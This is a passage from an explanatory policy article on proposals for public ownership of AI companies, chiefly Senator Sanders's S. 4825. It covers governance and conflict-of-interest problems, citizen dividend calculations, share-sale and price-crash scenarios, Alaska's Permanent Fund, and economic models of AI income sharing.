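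The bill gives the commission every vote attached to the fund's shares, rather than a list of decisions it could veto. In most American companies, a merger or a change to the corporate charter needs the votes of more than half of all shares, so a fund with exactly half could block one but not approve one on its own.

Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to train or release an AI model, so the commission would have to work through the board of directors to stop a release. Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on each board, but the bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Under the usual American rule, the candidates with the most votes win. If the government's fund held half the votes, it would therefore win every seat unless all the other shareholders voted for the same rival candidates.

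The fund's directors would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it hurt the company's finances, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill doesn't rank the goals, so a director who wanted to delay a model for safety testing and one who wanted to release it to keep the company solvent could both claim to be following the law.

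### Owner, regulator and customer

DeHaven doubts that a government can regulate AI companies neutrally while owning part of them. The government also buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute or subsidise them. Owning a stake gives it a reason to favour them in each of these roles.

The government already has a financial interest in AI profits, because it collects $21 in tax on every $100. By this measure, a donated 5 percent stake would hardly change the government's incentives, adding a claim on about $4 more. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would change them a great deal, bringing the total to $60.50.

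But the tax is the same whichever company earns the profit, whereas a stake in OpenAI pays off only if OpenAI does well. In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. If it had owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, Anthropic would have had good reason to wonder whether the controls were only about security. Altman's version, with 5 percent from every leading company, would mostly remove this problem, though the government would still have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers.

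The American Action Forum warns that companies could use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, and could get an advantage in bidding for federal contracts. Businesses might then choose an AI supplier for its political connections instead of its product. These predictions are plausible, but the think tank gives no example from the stakes the government already holds.

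Another concern is that the fund would have representatives on the boards of competing companies. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars the same person from being a director of two competitors. S. 4825 could put different people on each board, but they would all represent the same fund. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* asks how anyone would enforce that ban when every representative has the same goals.

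The argument about the boards seems right, but the think tank goes too far when it calls common ownership "generally illegal", since index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. The danger comes from combining half the votes with board seats across a whole industry.

Half-ownership would also weaken fines. If a regulator fined a company $1 billion, about $500 million of the loss would fall on the public's fund. The regulator would have to double the fine for it to cost the private owners as much as before.

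### Control against neutrality

Some supporters of public ownership want the government to have a say in company decisions. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes Todd Tucker, who argues that the money matters less than "greater democratic control over our era's most disruptive technology". Sanders also puts control ahead of payments, and wants the public to be able to "slow it down".

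Votes and board seats would give the public some powers that regulators often lack. A director can learn about a risky model while the company is still building it and can object without waiting for Congress to pass a law. According to the Congressional Research Service, government investments in AI companies in China often come with rights over decisions, so public owners can obtain such power. This doesn't show that they would use it for the public's benefit. Under S. 4825, much would depend on who chose the commissioners.

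A passive stake would avoid most of the boardroom problems, because the government could not put its allies on boards or steer several competitors at once. But the government would still profit when the share price rose, so it would have a reason to regulate gently.

To weaken that incentive, the fund would have to sell most of its AI shares and invest the money broadly. A rule that made AI companies charge less would then cost the fund money on its remaining AI shares but help the many other companies it had invested in. OpenAI's proposal allows for such a fund. But a fund that gives up its votes or sells its AI shares also gives up the control that Sanders wants, and a 5 percent stake offers little control to begin with.

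In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Bruce Schneier favor pursuing the two aims separately. They don't oppose a wealth fund outright, but they expect ownership to give companies more influence over the government. If Nvidia's value doubled, so would the value of the fund's stake, and the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips. They cite Norway as a warning. Its fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and they argue that the government's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy.

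The Norwegian example is weaker evidence than they suggest. Norway's government depended on oil mainly because of its petroleum income and its direct ownership of an oil company, and would have depended on it even if its fund had never bought an oil share. The taxes they favour as another way to raise money, such as one on the energy that data centres use, have a similar flaw. A government that relied on that tax would want more data centres, though it would not care which company paid.

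Sanders and Schneier propose to influence how AI develops through an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run their own models. Private companies would have to match or beat these models to win customers. Switzerland has made a start with Apertus, a language model that public researchers trained on appropriately licensed data, using a public supercomputer.

A public model avoids the conflict over share prices, because the government wouldn't own any part of the private companies. The government would still compete with companies that it regulates, which is also a conflict, though a more familiar one. Apertus is strong on transparency and compliance with European law, but Sanders and Schneier concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. Customers who want the most capable model would have little reason to switch,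 and a better public model could be very expensive. Even a successful public model would not let the public stop a private company from releasing something dangerous. The government would still need regulation for that, which Sanders and Schneier also support.

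## What the dividend would be worth and what it would do

However a public fund gets its shares, three numbers determine the citizen dividend:

payment per person = fund value × payout rate ÷ number of recipients

S. 4825 sets the payout rate at 5 percent of the fund's value each year. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. At that value, it would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States.

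Smaller stakes would pay far less. The 5 percent of OpenAI that Altman reportedly offered would pay each person about $6 a year at the company's $852 billion valuation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest target valuation at $1.25 trillion, which would raise the payment to $9.

Anthropic has had a public share price since November 2026, but published figures for its total value differ. On December 3, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion, with the shares at about $122. On the same day, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put it at $1.57 trillion, with the shares at about $119. The lower figure is probably based on fewer shares.

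| What the fund owns | Fund value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate for S. 4825 | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Half of Anthropic, higher value | $1.1 trillion | $55 billion | $161 |
| Half of Anthropic, lower value | $785 billion | $39 billion | $115 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

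### Which companies the $7 trillion must include

A fund that owns half of each company needs $14 trillion of companies to be worth $7 trillion. The leading model developers are worth far less. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June at $1.75 trillion. Adding Anthropic at $2.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion brings the total to $5.2 trillion. Half of that would pay about $380 a person, which is an overestimate because it includes SpaceX's rocket business, which the bill would exclude.

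Nvidia, which Sanders and Schneier value at about $5 trillion, would bring the total to $10.2 trillion. The remaining $3.8 trillion would have to come from other chipmakers and the AI businesses of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Nobody knows what those AI businesses are worth on their own, because the companies haven't separated them. The dividend would depend more on Nvidia than on any developer of AI models, and without Nvidia it would fall from $1,020 to about $660.

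The $1,020 is also a maximum. According to the U.S. Senate bill summary, the 5 percent goes to the Treasury for direct payments "as well as other measures", including health care, education and housing. Any money Congress spends on those other measures would reduce the direct payments.

### Turning shares into cash

Technology shares typically pay about 0.5 percent a year in cash, by Cameron's comparison. At that rate, $7 trillion of shares would bring in $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. To pay the other $315 billion of a $350 billion citizen dividend, the fund would have to sell shares or borrow. Otherwise people would have to wait until the companies paid larger dividends.

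Anthropic's stock market listing raised more money than any before it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion. The fund would have to sell more than three times that amount every year.

The market could probably absorb the sales if the fund sold a little each day. Investors traded about 2.3 billion Anthropic shares in the first two weeks, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). But much of that was people buying and reselling the same shares, whereas the fund would only sell. Investors who knew the fund would sell another $315 billion of shares every year would presumably pay somewhat less for them.

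Borrowing would let the fund keep its shares, but it is a bet on AI stocks with public debt, and it makes money only if the shares return more than the interest costs. Waiting is safest for the fund but doesn't help people who have just lost their jobs.

### When share prices fall

*Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) describes the company's first four days of trading. According to 快科技, the shares fell 36 percent from a first-day high of $115.10 to $73.85 on November 25, then closed at $121.04 on December 3. Based on the lower share count, a half stake in Anthropic would have paid each American $71 a year at the November 25 price and $117 at the December 3 price. S. 4825 would reduce these swings by basing the payout on the fund's average market value.

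Averaging helps much less if prices stay low for years. Suppose the whole $7 trillion fund lost 36 percent of its value just before its first payment, and share prices stayed at that level for three yearly payments, then recovered completely. The companies pay no dividends in this example, so the fund sells shares for every payment.

| | Pays 5% of current value | Pays a fixed $1,023 |
|---|---|---|
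| First payment | $655 | $1,023 |
| Second payment | $622 | $1,023 |
| Third payment | $591 | $1,023 |
| Original shares left | 86% | 77% |
| Fund value after prices recover | $6.0 trillion | $5.4 trillion |

If prices had never fallen, the fixed payments would have left the fund with $5.95 trillion. The slump therefore permanently costs the fund about $600 billion, even though every share is back at its old price. Paying a percentage instead protects the fund but shrinks people's checks by more than a third.

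A 5 percent payout is high even without a crash. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year but earned only the 3 percent that Norway expects after inflation would shrink by about 35 percent in 20 years, and so would its dividend. A sustainable 3 percent payout from $7 trillion would start at about $610 a person. Sanders's figure therefore depends on AI companies continuing to grow faster than the rest of the market.

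Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is mostly wrong, because an owner of half a company bears half of any fall in its value. A 36 percent drop would cost the public fund $2.5 trillion. The government would not lose money it had invested, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, and as a shareholder it would not have to cover the companies' debts. But if Congress had come to rely on $350 billion a year, it would have to cut payments or find the money elsewhere.

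### A concentrated fund or a broad one

Owning many AI companies spreads risk less than it seems, because their shares often fall together. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes investors treating Anthropic's stock as a proxy for AI shares in general. The companies also depend on each other for money. Prospect points out that Nvidia invests in AI companies that then buy its chips, so a fund that owned both would be exposed to much of the same risk through each.

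Baker argues in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI is probably in a massive bubble. Nvidia's value peaked at roughly 20 percent of American GDP, while Microsoft's peaked below 6 percent in the bubble of the late 1990s. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because a company's value depends on its future profits, and Nvidia sells all over the world. If the government instead adopted Baker's plan to replace the corporate income tax with non-voting shares in every company, and kept those shares in a fund, the fund would be far less exposed to a collapse in AI.

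It would still be somewhat exposed, because a few technology companies dominate the American stock market. Norway's more diversified fund lost about 3 percent of its value in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter is limited evidence, but a 3 percent loss is much easier to plan around than Anthropic's 36 percent fall in a few days.

A broad fund is weaker insurance against automation, because less of its money is in the companies that would gain the most. But a fund concentrated in AI companies would not protect people if AI disappointed investors. The Congressional Research Service notes that disappointing returns on AI investment could raise the risk of a recession, in which people would lose their jobs at the same time as their AI dividend fell.

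### Alaska's dividend and the state budget

Under Alaska's dividend formula, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. The state followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money after oil revenue collapsed. His veto cut the payment to $1,022. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature must appropriate the dividend each year and that a governor may veto it.

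A 2018 law let Alaska draw about 5 percent of its Permanent Fund's average value each year to pay for both the state budget and the dividend. The dividend formula is still law, but legislators now choose the amount. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022, according to Schena. It fell to $1,000 in 2025, although Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900, in line with the formula. The dividend for 2026 is $1,200.

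Paying $1,200 to each of Alaska's roughly 600,000 recipients costs about $720 million, or a fifth of what the state drew from its fund in fiscal year 2026. Alaska has no state income tax, so cutting the dividend is the easiest way to close a budget gap. A cut takes the same amount from a poor family as from a rich one of the same size. S. 4825 would similarly make dividends compete with other spending in Congress, because the same 5 percent could pay for checks, housing and health care.

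### What Alaska's payments did

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied whether Alaska's dividend made residents work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before 1982, a method called synthetic control. Over the following three decades, the dividend had no measurable effect on total employment. The share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, a 17 percent increase.

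Their explanation is that some people worked less while the spending created jobs for others, especially in local services. The match is imperfect because it rests on only a few years of data from before the first dividend, in a state with an oil boom. The spending effect might be smaller nationally, because Alaska's dividend brings in money that the fund earned mostly outside the state, whereas S. 4825's fund would raise much of its cash by selling shares to other Americans.

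The dividend has also reduced poverty. In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska*, Matthew Berman and Random Reamey (2016) corrected census figures that missed much of the money paid to children. They estimated that the dividend kept about 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line, depending on the year. A family of four receives four payments, a large help to people just below the line.

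None of this shows what happens when a dividend has to replace wages. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pays about $15,000 a year. An annual dividend of $1,000 is about 7 percent of that, and one of $3,000 is 20 percent, so nearly every Alaskan who could work still had good reason to. Larger payments may have larger effects. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites an American trial of $1,000 a month in which labour force participation fell by two to four percentage points. That trial was temporary, and its participants could still look for ordinary jobs.

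A dividend also wouldn't necessarily slow job losses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which laid-off workers spend less, but a company that automates shares the lost sales with its competitors. Companies therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. The excess is proportional to ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the income lost when AI takes over a task and N is the number of companies. An equal payment to everyone changes neither, so it raises living standards without reducing the excess. The paper finds that a tax on automation would reduce it.

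### How productive AI must be to fund a basic income

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates what it would take to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, about 11 percent of GDP. The model assumes that AI can automate 42 percent of tasks, that no new kinds of work appear, and that running AI systems uses up 60 percent of the income they generate. The required productivity of AI, relative to earlier automation, is proportional to

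(transfer as a share of GDP ÷ [public share × (1 − running costs)])^0.66

The public share is the part of AI income that the government collects through taxes or ownership. If that share is 14.5 percent, roughly the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks it can do to fund the dividend. This figure ranges from 4.8 to 7.6, depending on the assumed running costs. If the public share rises to a third, AI has to be only 3.2 times as productive.

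The gains diminish after that. If the 60.5 percent public claim under S. 4825 and the corporate tax covered all AI income, including what other businesses earn by using AI, the formula would require AI to be about 2.2 times as productive as earlier automation. The bill would reach only AI companies, so the true requirement would be higher. For a $1,020 dividend, which is about 1.1 percent of GDP, the formula requires AI to be only about 1.2 times as productive, even at today's public share.

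Nayebi offers these figures as a stress test, not a forecast, and there is no agreed measure of where AI stands on this scale today. In the model, a transfer is also easier to fund when a few companies dominate AI, because they earn larger profits, but citizens would then pay for part of their dividend through higher prices.

### Paying now or saving

Wossnig's simulation addresses whether a government should pay out its tax revenue from AI or save it. It follows 2,000 households in a country like Britain. In the model, foreign companies own the AI and take about 13 percent of national output abroad as licence fees. The government can tax AI revenue at 10 percent and save the proceeds, or tax the licence fees at 30 percent and give the money to residents.

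| | No tax | Tax and save | Tax and pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, % of output | 0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Government net worth, multiple of output | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Wealth inequality (Gini, 0 = equal) | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.506 |
| Foreign ownership of the country's capital | 69% | 51% | 40% |

Saving the money leaves the government much richer, while paying it out reduces inequality more. Wossnig leans towards saving, partly because a public fund would return ownership to the country, but in these runs foreign ownership fell further when residents got the cash. The two policies also use different taxes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of saving. It is also of little use for the United States, where most of the AI companies' owners are domestic.

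### Owning capital or receiving cash

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares universal basic capital with universal basic income in an economy where AI can do all essential work. Under universal basic capital, people own a share of the capital, so their income grows with the economy. A fixed cash payment falls behind unless the government keeps raising it. The two policies can give people the same incomes if a tax on capital funds the cash payment and the payment rises with capital income. But Growiec and colleagues expect wealthy owners to lobby for slower increases, and Alaska's unused formula suggests that a rule tying payments to a fund's income is easy to ignore.

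The case for giving citizens capital holds only if they can't sell their shares, because otherwise ownership will become concentrated again. Altman's plan fails this condition because it lets citizens sell their stock. S. 4825 meets it for individuals, but a fund that sells shares every year to pay the dividend is still gradually selling off the public's stake.

The economic models have different implications for which companies a fund should own. Growiec and colleagues expect computer hardware and robots to be the scarce resource in the long run and to earn nearly all income, while AI software earns almost none. Wossnig assumes that competition wipes out profits on hardware and that the lasting profit goes to whoever owns the AI models. If Growiec and colleagues are right, a stake in OpenAI alone would be a poor investment, and if Wossnig is right, a stake in data centers would be. S. 4825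 covers both hardware companies and AI developers, which is an advantage over a donated stake in one developer.

### Who is left out

Sanders's office promises a payment to "everyone in America", but the bill summary refers to "the American people", which might exclude millions of residents who aren't citizens. If only the roughly 270 million adults qualified, each would get about $1,300, and a family with several children would get less than if children also qualified. Alaska pays children too, but new arrivals must first live there for a full calendar year. The state originally planned to pay people more for each year they had lived there, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that plan in 1982.

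People outside the United States would get nothing, although AI may take their jobs too. Their governments could buy AI shares, as Norway's fund does, but most countries don't have the savings. They could also tax what AI companies earn from local customers. Wossnig finds that such a tax works wherever the servers are, though companies can avoid part of it by booking their fees in a low-tax country. The United States has threatened to retaliate against similar taxes on digital services, and Canada has repealed its own.

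Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base each company's contribution to a country's public fund on its sales there. This would give every country with paying customers some claim, but it would not cover one of the worst cases. If an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with AI, the sale would count towards the American fund even though the jobs were lost in the Philippines.
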